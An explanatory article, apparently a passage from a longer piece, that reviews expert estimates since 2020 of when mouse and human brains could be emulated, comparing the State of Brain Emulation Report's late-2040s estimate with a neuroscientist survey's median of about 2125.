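# When could a human brain be emulated? Expert estimates since 2020

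## What an emulation date is a date for

Whole brain emulation means running a model of a complete brain on a computer. The model copies enough of the brain's working parts to behave as the original does, and for the same reasons. Nobody has yet fully emulated the brain of any animal. Since 2020, neuroscientists, engineers and companies have published estimates of when somebody will emulate a mouse or human brain, and some of the human dates are most of a century apart. The estimates differ partly because people disagree about biology and money, and partly because they use the word "emulation" for different things.

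*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap written after a workshop at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, is the usual starting point. Sandberg and Bostrom called it a "first draft" and listed the technologies that emulation would require. They concluded, largely from trends in the price of computing, that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if models of neurons' electrical behaviour are detailed enough. By the early 2020s, new microscopes, methods for switching neurons on and off with light, and machine learning had changed the field, but nobody had brought these advances together, according to the project page of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. Carboncopies, a non-profit that promotes brain emulation, has also been working on its own revision of the roadmap.

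### Emulation and simulation

Sandberg and Bostrom borrowed the word "emulation" from computer science, where it means software that imitates another machine by reproducing its inner workings, much as a laptop can run games written for a long-dead console. Their formal version is short. Treat the brain as a system whose state x changes from moment to moment under a rule f, which also depends on the inputs I, and which produces outputs O through a second rule g:

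x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A computer model has its own state, X, and its own rules, F and G. It simulates the brain if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain only if F is also the same rule as f, apart from a relabelling of the states. Read strictly, this standard would rule out emulating any real brain, because brains are probably chaotic and a tiny error at the start would grow until the model and the brain behaved differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore require only that the emulation stay within the range of things the original might have done if exposed to the same noise.

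*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model will write like the diarist, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up, because the diary holds far too little information to specify the diarist's brain. An emulation of the diarist would recall the memory or report that there was none.

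In practice neuroscientists use "simulation" more widely, for any computer model of neurons or brains, whether or not anyone has shown that it matches a real one. In that sense a human-sized simulation already exists. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China ran 86 billion model neurons, about as many as a human brain has, on some 14,000 graphics processors at 1/120th of natural speed. Schons (2026), in *Building Brains on a Computer*, notes that they had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan, which cannot show single cells, and that they gave each neuron about 600 connections, a tenth to a fifth of the real number. The simulation was a considerable feat of computing, but it was not an emulation of anyone's brain. People who know the difference still swap the two words. For example, the Allen Institute (2026) used "simulation" in the headline of *How far are we from human brain simulation*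 but wrote mostly about emulation.

The date depends heavily on how much detail the model has to copy, which is an open question. The 2008 roadmap lists eleven levels, from large functional modules down to quantum states. For each level where they could, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the earliest year in which a million dollars would buy enough processing power to run a human brain. Their supercomputer trend gave 2019 for simple spiking neurons, 2033 with ion channels and electrical currents added, and 2044 with the cell's metabolic chemistry as well. Changing the level of detail alone moved the date by 25 years, and the rough consensus at their workshop was that the right level lay somewhere within this range of detail. These dates were for hardware only and assumed that somebody would by then know what to run on it.

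### What an emulation needs

A neuron, or nerve cell, sends brief electrical pulses, called spikes, along thin fibres to other neurons. Neurons pass signals to each other at junctions called synapses, where the gap is typically 20 to 30 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) wide. A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a brain, or in a piece of one, and the synapses between them. Connectomics is the field that makes such maps.

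Zanichelli and colleagues break emulation into three capabilities: recording a living brain's activity, mapping its wiring, and building and running a model from both kinds of data.

Recording has to happen while the animal is alive. Electrodes detect individual spikes, but only in hundreds to a few thousand cells. Microscopes can record up to about a million neurons at once in a mouse, using proteins that glow when a cell is active, but they are usually too slow to separate one spike from the next. Modellers need these recordings to set the numbers in the model and then to check it against activity that was not used to set them. Nobody has yet recorded 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at the level of single cells. The best efforts reach about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and half the neurons of a worm.

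Mapping has no such time limit because it is done after death, and a laboratory can spend years on a preserved brain. This is a major reason forecasters are more hopeful about maps than about recordings.

The model is a very large set of equations, at least one for each neuron. Each equation has adjustable numbers that set how easily the cell fires, how quickly it recovers and how strongly each synapse acts. A connectome shows which equations to link but doesn't determine most of the adjustable numbers, so researchers prize aligned datasets, which combine recorded activity and a connectome from the same animal. Such datasets are rare. For one of them, researchers from Harvard, the Janelia research campus and Google recorded about 70,000 neurons in a single zebrafish larva and then scanned the same brain with an electron microscope. To compare a model's behaviour with an animal's, researchers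 must also give it a body, usually a virtual one.

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap listed scanning, interpreting the scan, and simulation as the capabilities needed. They hoped that researchers could infer what a neuron does from its structure, though they marked this as one of the roadmap's main uncertainties. Recording living brains has since become a requirement in its own right, at least until somebody shows that structure alone is enough.

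### Mapping a brain

Mapping a brain begins with treating the tissue with chemicals that preserve its fine structure. The laboratory then has two main options. It can cut the brain into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph them with an electron microscope, or it can use expansion microscopy, which involves soaking the tissue in a gel that swells to perhaps twenty times its original width so that an ordinary light microscope can make out the synapses.

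Either way, the images need extremely high resolution, because the thinnest nerve fibres are only tens of nanometres across. A typical target is a voxel (three-dimensional pixel) measuring 10 to 15 nanometres on each side. At 10 nanometres and one byte per voxel, imaging a whole mouse brain would produce roughly half an exabyte, or half a billion gigabytes.

The next step is segmentation, in which software aligns the images and traces each neuron from one image to the next. The software can break one neuron into pieces (a split) or join two neurons together (a merge). These errors add up along long fibres. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) uses an error rate of 0.001% as an illustration. A fibre one centimetre long crosses more than 300,000 slices, each 30 nanometres thick, so at one error per 100,000 slices it would contain about three errors, each of which can attach a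 whole branch to the wrong cell.

The last step is proofreading, in which people have so far done most of the work of finding and repairing splits and merges. According to Schons, a fruit fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes to proofread. A complex mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more. Much of the recent optimism about dates rests on the hope that software will take over this work.

The same five animals come up in nearly every forecast. The neuron counts and brain volumes below come from *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the website of the report by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025). The last column shows how far mapping had got by late 2025.

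| Animal | Neurons | Brain volume | Wiring mapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | 0.002 mm³ | about ten individuals |
| Larval zebrafish | about 100,000 | 0.08 mm³ | whole brain imaged, proofreading under way |
| Adult fruit fly | about 140,000 | 0.04 mm³ | one female brain; one male brain and nerve cord |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 420–460 mm³ | 1 mm³ of visual cortex, only partly proofread |
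| Human | about 86 billion | 1–1.5 million mm³ | 1 mm³ of temporal cortex, 104 neurons fully proofread |

A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly, and a human has about 1,200 times as many as a mouse. The fly is the largest adult animal on the list with a finished map. The male fly's map is so recent that *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) was still introducing it to the public that September.

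### Five events that forecasters date

Sandberg and Bostrom set out a ladder of achievements, from a bare scan of a brain up to the survival of a particular person. Recent forecasts mostly concern five events, which fit on that ladder:

- A mouse connectome: a proofread map of some 70 million neurons and their synapses. Nothing runs.
- A human connectome: the same kind of map for 86 billion neurons.
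- A generic mouse emulation: a running model of a typical mouse, built from data on many animals, that behaves and learns as mice do.
- A generic human emulation: a running model of a typical human brain, with the ordinary human range of behaviour and learning but nobody's life history in particular.
- A personal emulation that can learn: a running model of one individual that keeps most of that person's memories and skills and goes on acquiring new ones.

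The roadmap explicitly describes a scan or a database as a milestone, not an emulation. The worm's wiring diagram came out in 1986, and forty years later there is still no convincing digital worm. So even a well-founded date for a mouse connectome is only an estimate of when one of the inputs to a mouse emulation will be available.

Running models can be held to very different standards. One of the roadmap's lower levels requires only a substantial range of basic brain activity, such as a recognisable state of deep sleep. A team could reach it with a model that never does anything a mouse would do, and could fairly announce a functional brain emulation in the 2008 sense. The next level, species-generic emulation, requires the full range of typical behaviour and the capacity to learn.

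Learning is harder to emulate than it looks on such a list. A connectome is a snapshot, while a living brain keeps strengthening, growing and pruning its connections. A model without rules for those changes might recall events from before the scan but be unable to form new memories. Some researchers set a more demanding goal. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy of the human brain?* (2026) describes a "digital twin brain", a model of one living person that takes in new measurements as that person's brain changes. This goal differs from copying a preserved brain once, and would have its own date.

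The roadmap has levels above personal emulation for consciousness (whether the emulation has experiences) and personal identity (whether it really is the person it copies). Sandberg and Bostrom included these for completeness but largely set them aside, since nobody knows how to test for them.

Two published dates for a human emulation show how much the estimate depends on which event is being dated. Schons, who led the 2025 report, expects the first human emulation in the late 2040s. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed neuroscientists and got a median answer of about 2125. Schons's date is for a generic emulation. He expects the first models to pool data from many individuals, and his estimate doesn't cover reproducing a particular person's memories and personality. The survey defined an emulation as a digital brain whose responses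 would be "indistinguishable from the biological version on which it was based", so it would have to copy a particular person. If a laboratory in 2048 ran a model that talked, reasoned and learned like a typical adult but had no particular person's memories, Schons's estimate would be correct, and the neuroscientists' median of 2125 could still be correct too.

The two figures are also different kinds of estimate. The late 2040s is an optimistic date that depends on success with smaller brains first, whereas the median respondent gave emulation a 50% chance by 2125 and a 10% chance by 2075.

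Different definitions explain only part of the gap between estimates. The same neuroscientists put the emulation of a worm at around 2045, while Schons thinks a good emulation of a fly or a larval fish, which has several hundred times as many neurons, could arrive within three to eight years. A worm has very little individual history to preserve, so the difference between a generic and a personal emulation can hardly explain that disagreement.

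## The State of Brain Emulation Report and a human date in the late 2040s

The late-2040s date for a generic human emulation is an estimate by Maximilian Schons, the physician who led the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. He gives it in the guide and the essay that he wrote alone to accompany the report, and he labels the guide's views as his own. The report is a technical review with five authors that draws on hundreds of published papers, but the date depends on several steps that nobody has yet carried out.

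### How the report came about

In November 2024 Schons and Isaak Freeman, a doctoral student at MIT, started writing an article about brain emulation and realised they had no basis for half of what they wanted to claim. The State of Brain Emulation Report describes a literature scattered over hundreds of papers, with much of the current knowledge shared only in private conversations. Three more authors joined them: Niccolò Zanichelli, a computational biologist; Philip Shiu, who had built a model of the fruit fly's brain at UC Berkeley; and Anton Arkhipov, who has led the development of mouse brain models at the Allen Institute in Seattle. They released a preprint of the report in October 2025 and the final version, 175 pages long, in January 2026. Another 41 experts contributed, from MIT, Harvard, Google and elsewhere.

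The State of Brain Emulation Report reviewed work on five species, from worm to human. It also scored twelve prominent brain models on ten biological features. According to the summary by Zanichelli and colleagues, the models did well on wiring, but few researchers had checked them properly against behaviour.

Fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so any expert review will come largely from people who want the field to succeed. Zanichelli and colleagues disclose that Shiu owns shares in Eon Systems, a brain emulation company, and that Schons owns the firm that coordinated the project and helped fund it. They used language models to search the literature, extract data and draft some sections, then checked the results themselves.

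The State of Brain Emulation Report defines "whole brain" explicitly because researchers use the phrase loosely. Some published "whole-brain" recordings miss a large share of the neurons. In the fruit fly, the best recordings that separate individual cells reach about 1,500 neurons, or 1% of the total. The report's preprint set the threshold at 90% of neurons, and the final version raised it to 95% of neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. The change makes no practical difference yet, since no recording of any animal reaches even the lower threshold.

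The final version also sets a minimum standard for calling a model an emulation. The model must include nearly all the neurons, follow an accurate map of the synapses, distinguish between types of cell and run at the timescale of spikes. It doesn't have to learn, and each neuron can be a "point neuron", a simple model that ignores the cell's shape. In Schons's guide, a "faithful" emulation must also grow and prune its connections, model the chemical signals that alter how neurons respond, represent each neuron in several compartments and control a virtual body.

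### The shortage of data

The report's main finding is that emulations are limited by the amount and quality of experimental data, rather than by hardware or algorithms. The worm is the clearest case. Schons notes that a computer chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, and a worm has only 300. But modellers lack the information to set the numbers in their equations. Recordings from 284 worms add up to only tens of hours, mostly at ten frames a second or slower. When a worm crawls freely, its head swings so fast that the best recordings capture less than a third of its neurons.

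Adding biological detail makes the shortage of measurements worse. Schons estimates that a detailed model neuron can easily have 50,000 adjustable numbers, which comes to 7 billion for a fly. With so many numbers and so few measurements, many different settings can fit the same recording equally well, so the modeller can't tell which is closest to the animal. Longer recordings of the same kind would not fully solve this. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore call for experiments that switch chosen neurons on or off and measure how the rest respond.

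Current recording methods fall far short of what larger brains require. The best optical recordings follow a million mouse neurons about 20 times a second, which gives 20 million measurements a second. Schons sets the requirement for a whole mouse brain at 200 measurements a second from each of 70 million neurons, or 14 billion a second, which is 700 times as many. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that data-gathering capacity has grown roughly fivefold per decade since the 1980s. At that rate, a 700-fold increase would take about 40 years. They also report that neural recording has improved faster since 2008, about a hundredfold in 17 years, and at that rate the increase would take about 24 years. These rates would put whole-mouse recording somewhere between 2050 and the mid-2060s. A human brain would require 1,200 times as many measurements as a mouse brain, and Schons thinks that recording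 one could take centuries or prove impossible.

The finding holds best for small animals. For a mouse or a human, Zanichelli and colleagues do list memory and the speed at which processors exchange data as hardware limits. They also describe working out what a neuron does from its structure as an unsolved problem. More data would help, but someone also has to invent a working method.

### Dates, costs and error bars

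The report's official summary has emulations of small brains arriving "within the decade" for somewhat more than $100 million. For humans it gives no year. It suggests that governments, philanthropists and industry might form a coalition for the purpose in about a decade or more, with at least $10 billion. Schons goes further in his essay:

| Emulation | Optimistic date | Optimistic cost | Error bars |
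|---|---|---|---|
| Animal with under a million neurons | 3 to 8 years (about 2029 to 2034) | about $100 million | none given |
| Mouse | 2030s | about $1 billion | 10 more years, 10 times the cost |
| Human | late 2040s | tens of billions of dollars | 20 to 50 more years, 10 times the cost |

The mouse and human dates depend on a convincing emulation of a smaller brain. In his guide, Schons adds that they also assume generous funding for the intermediate steps and no major setbacks. He puts a mouse emulation in the mid-2030s but allows that it could take 10 to 20 years longer.

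Adding 20 to 50 years to the late 2040s gives a range from the late 2060s to the late 2090s. Schons's full range for a human emulation therefore runs from the late 2040s to the end of the century, and the price could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. All his error bars extend towards later dates and higher costs, and he gives no probability for the late 2040s.

Readers can vary the assumptions in the Brain Emulation Guesstimator, a cost and timeline estimator that accompanies the essay. They choose an animal and an imaging method and get an itemised budget. Zanichelli and colleagues published every formula with its inputs and units, so anyone can check the sums or propose a different figure. But the Guesstimator prices a project on the assumption that its methods work, and it can't show whether the resulting model would behave like a mouse.

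All these dates are for generic emulations, and even Schons's budget for an insect includes recordings from 50 individuals.

### From "absurd" to plausible

Schons first heard people seriously discussing brain emulation in 2023, and he found the idea absurd. That year the Wellcome Trust, a British research foundation, published an estimate that mapping one mouse brain could take up to 17 years and cost $7–21 billion in proofreading alone.

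Three developments changed Schons's mind. Expansion microscopy became good enough for tracing neurons. E11 Bio, a research non-profit, developed protein "barcodes" that give each neuron its own colour, so that software can recognise pieces of the same cell. And Google Research released PATHFINDER, a tracing tool that cuts human proofreading by a factor of about 80. He now thinks a team could map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million.

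These three advances are good reasons to revise an estimate for a mouse connectome, but weaker reasons to revise one for a mouse emulation, because they all concern mapping. Expansion microscopy may also help modellers, since it can reveal which proteins are present at a synapse, but none of the three makes it easier to record activity in a living brain.

Schons does not expect AI to make the work go faster than this, although PATHFINDER is itself an AI system. He describes emulation as a chain of dozens of steps that mostly have to happen in order, many of which involve handling tissue at speeds set by chemistry and physics. If such work takes up half of a ten-year project, even infinitely fast software would still leave five years. The field also depends on expensive equipment and on skills that take years of lab work to learn, and ethical limits restrict its use of human brain tissue.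 Researchers could also discover new obstacles, for instance that a good model needs labels for hundreds of different molecules instead of a few.

This argument shows that AI can't make emulation immediate, but not that emulation must take decades. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, estimates how long the physical work would take if a superintelligent AI did everything else. Growing neurons and experimenting on them would take 3 to 12 months, testing the method on a mouse 2 to 4 months, and scanning a human brain another 2 to 4. The total is at least six months and more likely over a year, with about $10 billion of equipment. If that is roughly right, most of Schons's two decades would be spent raising money, training people, designing experiments and recovering from failures. Very capable AI might shorten several of these tasks.

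### Reception

The Allen Institute wrote in May 2026 that human brain emulation was now a question of when rather than if, and was "likely a few decades away". It repeated the estimate of three to eight years for the fly and the zebrafish. Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, called the report the most useful quantitative update to the roadmap that he had seen. Neither assessment is independent, since Arkhipov, who works at the institute, co-wrote the report, and Sandberg is listed as a contributor.

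The LessWrong post is by someone further removed from the report, who "basically" agrees with Schons about the dates. But the post relies mainly on the report for its facts, so it adds little separate evidence. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, 173 forecasters answered *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) and put the date at November 2073. That is about 25 years later than Schons's optimistic date, but well within his error bars.

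### How much of the human date is extrapolation

The step to a fly or a larval fish has the most evidence behind it. Researchers have already mapped two fly brains and can record most of a larval zebrafish's neurons, though only about once a second. Even here, Schons says the estimate of three to eight years comes from dozens of conversations with experts and guesses informed by trends. His budget allots about $75 million to recording and mapping the 50 animals, $10 million mainly to a virtual body, $1 million to a connectome with molecular labels and $15 million to a reserve. He also expects to need experiments on how connections grow and how chemical signals interact, but he leaves out their cost as too uncertain to guess, so the $100 million is closer to a minimum than a central estimate.

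Nobody has reached this first milestone. When a demonstration by Eon Systems spread online in March 2026 as a "fruit fly upload", Carboncopies warned in *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* that such claims bypass scientific scrutiny.

If recording a whole mouse brain is unlikely before 2050, emulating one in the 2030s requires a new method that doesn't depend on such a recording. Schons proposes training a machine-learning model to predict how neurons behave from their shape, wiring and molecules, much as speech-recognition software learns from audio paired with transcripts. Researchers would record small blocks of living brain, map the same blocks after death and train the model on the pairs. They could then apply it to whole brains that they had mapped but never recorded.

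Schons cites some support for this from a 2021 experiment. Holler and colleagues measured the strength of synapses in mouse cortex, then imaged them with an electron microscope, and found that a synapse's size predicted its strength. But strength is only one of the properties a modeller needs, and Schons himself calls the wider approach speculative and unproven.

He also can't say how much training data it would need. He measures the data in cubic millimetre-hours, each of which is one hour of recording from one cubic millimetre of brain that researchers then map, and he thinks it could take 100, 1,000 or 10,000 of them. He suggests recording each block for ten hours and hopes to bring the cost down to between $0.5 million and $5 million per cubic millimetre. On those figures the data could cost between $5 million and $5 billion, and the upper figure is five times his optimistic budget for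 the mouse.

The schedule leaves little room for delay. Schons allows two to ten years to find out whether the method works, and up to eight for the first small emulation. If either takes the full time, it will finish in about 2034 or 2035, when the mouse emulation is due.

The estimated time from a mouse emulation to a human one depends almost entirely on how fast costs fall. Schons reasons that a human brain is about a thousand times larger than a mouse's, and that if costs fall as the price of computing has under Moore's law, the step takes roughly 20 years. (Halving the cost every two years for 20 years makes it about a thousand times lower.) If costs fall as steeply as those of DNA sequencing did, it might take less than ten. Twenty years after a mouse emulation in the mid-2030s would be the mid-2050s, so his optimistic human date assumes a shorter gap.

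His budgets can account for the difference. If the human project has $30 billion, 30 times as much as the mouse project, the cost per neuron has to fall about 40-fold instead of 1,200-fold. If that cost halves every two years, the fall takes about 11 years, which puts human emulation in the second half of the 2040s.

Mapping costs have fallen more slowly than that in the past. They went from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm to about $100 for recent zebrafish larvae, halving roughly every five years over almost 40 years. At that rate, a 40-fold fall would take nearly 30 years and put the human emulation in the 2060s. But progress was uneven, with a long pause before rapid gains since the 2010s, and automatic proofreading could bring another sudden drop, so the later date is no more certain than the earlier one. In *The Future of the Brain, past and present*, Mineault (2026), who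 also contributed to the 2025 report, reviewed forecasts that neuroscientists published in 2014 and concluded that the field is very bad at predicting exponential technology.

Forecasting from a cost curve also means assuming that the same methods will work on a human brain. Many of the best recordings in animals depend on engineering their neurons to glow when active, which researchers can't do in living people. Implanted electrodes in humans pick up roughly 300 to 1,200 neurons. Schons expects modellers will have to learn how structure relates to activity in other species, probably including other primates, or in lab-grown human tissue, and then hope that the same relationship holds in the human brain.

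There is also some doubt about what the late-2040s emulation could do. According to the LessWrong post, Schons describes a "frozen" brain, whose synapses never change. Such a model might behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes. Schons's guide and essay, however, both list changing connections among the necessary parts of an emulation. He has no cost estimate for that part, even for a fly, and the experiments are hard to design. To learn how a synapse changes over hours or days, researchers would need to look at it repeatedly inside an intact brain, but the microscopes that show synapses in enough detail work only on dead tissue.

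## The survey in which neuroscientists put human emulation around 2125

Schons's dates are one person's estimate, while the median of about 2125 comes from a survey of neuroscientists, most of whom probably don't work on emulation. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues ran the survey mainly to find out how neuroscientists think the brain stores long-term memories. They asked about emulation to test those views, because if memories lie in the brain's physical structure, a good enough copy of that structure should have the same memories.

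### Respondents and questions

Between August and October 2024, the team emailed two groups. The first was 305 researchers who had published on engrams (the physical traces that memories leave in the brain) or on using electron microscopy to study learning and memory. The second was 4,125 people with abstracts at COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience, between 2022 and 2024. The team offered the first group $75 for completing the survey and the second $20.

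Among people whose email addresses worked, 33 engram researchers (12.1%) and 279 of the conference group (7.3%) responded, for a total of 312. Only 230 finished, and the questions about dates were in the fifth of six sections, so the date estimates probably come from about 230 people. With response rates this low, people who like the idea of emulation could easily be overrepresented. The team reduced that risk by telling invitees only that the survey was about the neuroscience of memory.

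To count as an emulation, a digital brain had to "replicate the internal causal structure of the original brain" as well as its behaviour. The team then asked when "there will have existed a whole brain emulation of at least one member" of three species: the worm, the mouse and the human. Respondents gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that this would have happened. The medians were:

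| Animal | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

Each row shows how unsure a typical respondent was. It doesn't show how much respondents disagreed with each other.

The dates are approximate because respondents had to pick the closest year from a list. The list went up in ten-year steps from 2025 to 2095, then jumped to 2125, 2150 and 2200. The median of 2125 for humans could therefore represent any date between about 2110 and 2137.

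The last option was "Never", and Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues don't explain how they counted it. About 10% of respondents gave human emulation less than a 10% chance of ever happening, so presumably at least that many chose "Never" for humans. If the team ranked "Never" after 2200, the median already accounts for these sceptics. If they left them out, the median for the whole group would be the same as the reported one or later. The preprint links to the individual responses, so anyone can recalculate the median.

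### What respondents thought about memory

Poo, Pignatelli, Ryan and colleagues claimed in *What is memory?* (2016) that there was "a clear consensus" that the brain stores memories in specific groups of synapses. The survey team took its main question about memory from this claim. In the survey, 70.5% agreed that long-term memory consists mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and the strength of those connections, rather than in molecular details. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to build an emulation from a connectome.

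Other answers were less encouraging. A majority thought that reading a memory out of a brain would require the types and locations of at least some individual biomolecules, which a standard connectome leaves out. The team also asked whether it would be possible, in principle, to read even one specific memory, such as the route through a maze or a password, from a perfect snapshot of a brain, molecules included. Only 45.6% agreed, and 32.1% disagreed. When asked what else they might need, 46.5% chose measurements of changing brain activity and 43.0% chose information about the animal's experiences and mental states.

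The team then asked respondents to imagine a brain successfully preserved by aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, which fixes the tissue with chemicals and then cools it into a glass-like solid. The median probability that such a brain would still hold enough information to decode at least some long-term memories was 41%. In two further questions, the median probability that an emulation would accurately reproduce the original's long-term memory behaviour was 40% if modellers had a complete map of the brain's structure but recordings only from other members of the species. It was 62% if they also had detailed recordings from the same individual.

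The 40% is the chance that one particular set of data would be enough to emulate a human brain. Gizmodo's *This Survey Asked Neuroscientists If Memories Can Be Extracted From the Dead* instead reported it as the chance that we might one day emulate a human brain at all.

That data resembles the data in Schons's plan to predict how neurons behave from their structure. His generic emulation would not have to keep an individual's memories, so respondents might have given his plan better odds. The 62% is not much help for a human emulation, since nobody knows how to record the cells of a whole living human brain in detail.

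Answers to the question about decoding memories clustered around 10% and around 75%, so the median of 41% describes neither group well. Respondents tended to assume that their colleagues would answer as they did.

Background and expertise made little measurable difference to respondents' answers. The median for decoding memories was 30% among the engram researchers and 50% among the conference group, but the gap could be chance (p = 0.10), partly because the first group was so small. Laboratory scientists and theorists gave similar answers, as did people with and without doctorates. Older respondents were somewhat more sceptical. People who rated themselves as experts on memory were slightly more doubtful that anyone could build an emulation from a preserved brain without first recording its activity. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues don't give separate emulation dates for the engram and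 conference groups, so the engram researchers may expect emulation later than the headline figures.

### The case for a late date

Neuroscientists don't know which data an emulation would need to capture memory, so it is hard to say how long collecting the data will take. Geneticists can read a gene because they know that each group of three DNA letters specifies one building block of a protein. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues point out that memory researchers agree that synapses matter but have found no equivalent code.

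Even the role of synapses is less settled than the 70.5% suggests. Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019), in *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*, found that the vast majority of studies support a role for synapses in storing memories, but that conclusive evidence was still missing. Many synapses sit on dendritic spines, which are tiny bumps on neurons. In mature tissue from the hippocampus, a region important for memory, these spines disappear when the tissue is chilled and grow back when it warms. Yet surgeons sometimes cool patients until their brain activity stops, and the patients keep their memories. Memories may therefore not be stored only in the exact arrangement of spines.

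Researchers also mean different things by "storage." According to The Transmitter's *What makes memories last*, molecular neuroscientists usually mean a particular set of strengthened synapses, while systems neuroscientists mean, more abstractly, information that a circuit represents through its computations. A team that accepted the second view would need to know much more about a circuit's activity than a wiring diagram could show.

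One practical test of the field's progress is a $100,000 prize for reading one nontrivial memory from a static map of synapses. Aspirational Neuroscience, a group run by the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth, offers the prize, according to Brain Inspired's *BI 227 Decoding Memories*. Carboncopies says no one has yet truly demonstrated this. An emulation of a particular person would have to preserve a lifetime of such memories, although its builders might copy them without being able to read them.

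Andrew McKenzie, one of the survey's three authors, thinks the doubters are probably wrong. In *How likely is brain preservation to work* (McKenzie, 2024), he argues that long-term memories must lie in stable physical patterns, since they last for years and survive cardiac arrest. Researchers could then work out how structure determines function from experiments on other brains, without recording each brain they want to copy. The evidence from cooled patients supports the claim about memory, but it doesn't identify which patterns matter or show that current methods can preserve and detect them. McKenzie lists changes to the shape of molecules as one way preservation could fail. A neuroscientist could accept his whole argument and still expect emulation to take a century.

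The other main reason for caution is that nobody has turned the worm's wiring diagram into a convincing emulation. Davy Deng, a doctoral student quoted in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, concludes that a wiring diagram alone doesn't contain enough information. Another student quoted there, Jeffrey Brown, says that researchers have no agreed standard for when a model is good enough. Since researchers still haven't convincingly emulated the smallest brain on the list after this long, a date in the next century for a brain with 86 billion neurons doesn't seem overly cautious.

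But slow progress on the worm may reflect limited effort as much as difficulty. Zanichelli and colleagues found few people working on emulation, and researchers have recorded little worm activity. Forty years of work by a small field with poor instruments is weak evidence about what a large, well-funded field could do.

### How much weight the date can bear

The gaps between the survey's dates are odd. The median dates for emulating a worm and a mouse are 20 years apart, although a mouse has more than 200,000 times as many neurons as a worm. The gap between mouse and human is 60 years, for an increase of only about 1,200 times. The second gap may be longer because researchers can't experiment on people as they do on mice, and because a person has far more memories to reproduce. Respondents may also have picked a date that felt distant enough without working through the steps.

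Some of the answers are also hard to reconcile. Respondents gave nearly the same median probability for decoding a few memories (41%) as for building an emulation that reproduced the animal's memory in general (40%), although the second should require far more information. At least half of them put the chance that an emulation would be possible at 62% or less, even with a complete map and recordings from the same individual, yet the median respondent was 90% confident that a human emulation would exist by 2200. The two results may reflect the answers of different people, or respondents may expect future researchers to have better data than the question described. If the team left out the "Never" answers, that would also explain part of the difference.

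The survey's wording may also have affected the answers. A list of years can influence people who have little basis for choosing a date, and this list had no option between 2095 and 2125. Similar questions can produce very different dates. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' answers to two related questions were 69 years apart, according to a comment on *When do experts think human level AI will be created*. Some respondents to the neuroscience survey complained that "emulation" was ambiguous. Hundreds of written comments might show what respondents had in mind, but Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues haven't analysed them.

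Most respondents probably also knew little about the cost of mapping a brain. The team's search for engram researchers found some people who use electron microscopes to study memory, but the great majority of the sample came from COSYNE. These respondents study how neurons and circuits work, so they can better judge whether a connectome would be enough than how soon anyone could afford one. They also have less reason than emulation researchers to hope for an early date.

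The authors have a stake in the subject. According to the preprint's competing interests statement, McKenzie works for Oregon Brain Preservation, a non-profit that preserves brains after death, and Emil Kendziorra runs and part-owns Tomorrow Biostasis, a company in the same field. A grant from CryoDAO, a research association with Kendziorra on its board, paid for the survey. Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston has written a book that argues for abolishing death. In a later survey, 334 American doctors gave a median 25% chance that an ideally preserved patient could eventually be revived. Afterwards, Zeleznikow-Johnston wrote in *According to doctors, how feasible is preserving the dying for future revival?* that he was "obviously not a dispassionate scientist".

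These interests give more reason to be careful with the 40% figure than with the 2125 date. People who sell or promote brain preservation benefit if scientists think it might work, but they don't need emulation to arrive soon, because their customers expect to wait.

The survey's age is a bigger problem for the dates. The team sent its invitations to the conference group on 3 October 2024, the date of the *Nature* issue that carried Philip Shiu's model of the fly brain. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues suggest the model may have made some respondents more optimistic. But the survey closed before most of the advances in imaging and tracing that persuaded Schons that a mouse connectome could be cheap. If respondents chose late dates because they thought mapping would take many decades, they might now choose earlier ones. If they were more worried about what a map leaves out, cheaper maps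 should change their answers much less. Their views on memory point towards the second explanation, but the team didn't publish an analysis of why they chose those dates. McKenzie has called for a repeat of the survey.

Forecasters on Metaculus are more optimistic about this century. In late 2025, their median was November 2073, about 50 years earlier than the neuroscientists'. They gave roughly even odds of emulation by the date at which the median neuroscientist gave 10%. But their forecast is very uncertain. Its middle half runs from January 2042 to 2207, a range Metaculus also displays beside *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route to human-level digital intelligence?* (2016). That leaves a 25% chance that nobody will have emulated a human brain by 2207, whereas the median neuroscientist put the chance of failure by 2200 at only 10%.

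## Workshops and start-ups that propose emulation within five to ten years

The earliest dates for a human emulation come from people who want to build one quickly, mostly engineers, AI researchers and company founders. They ask how soon emulation could arrive if somebody treated it as urgent, and their dates start in 2028. Many are in a hurry because they expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work) soon and hope that emulated people could help keep it safe.

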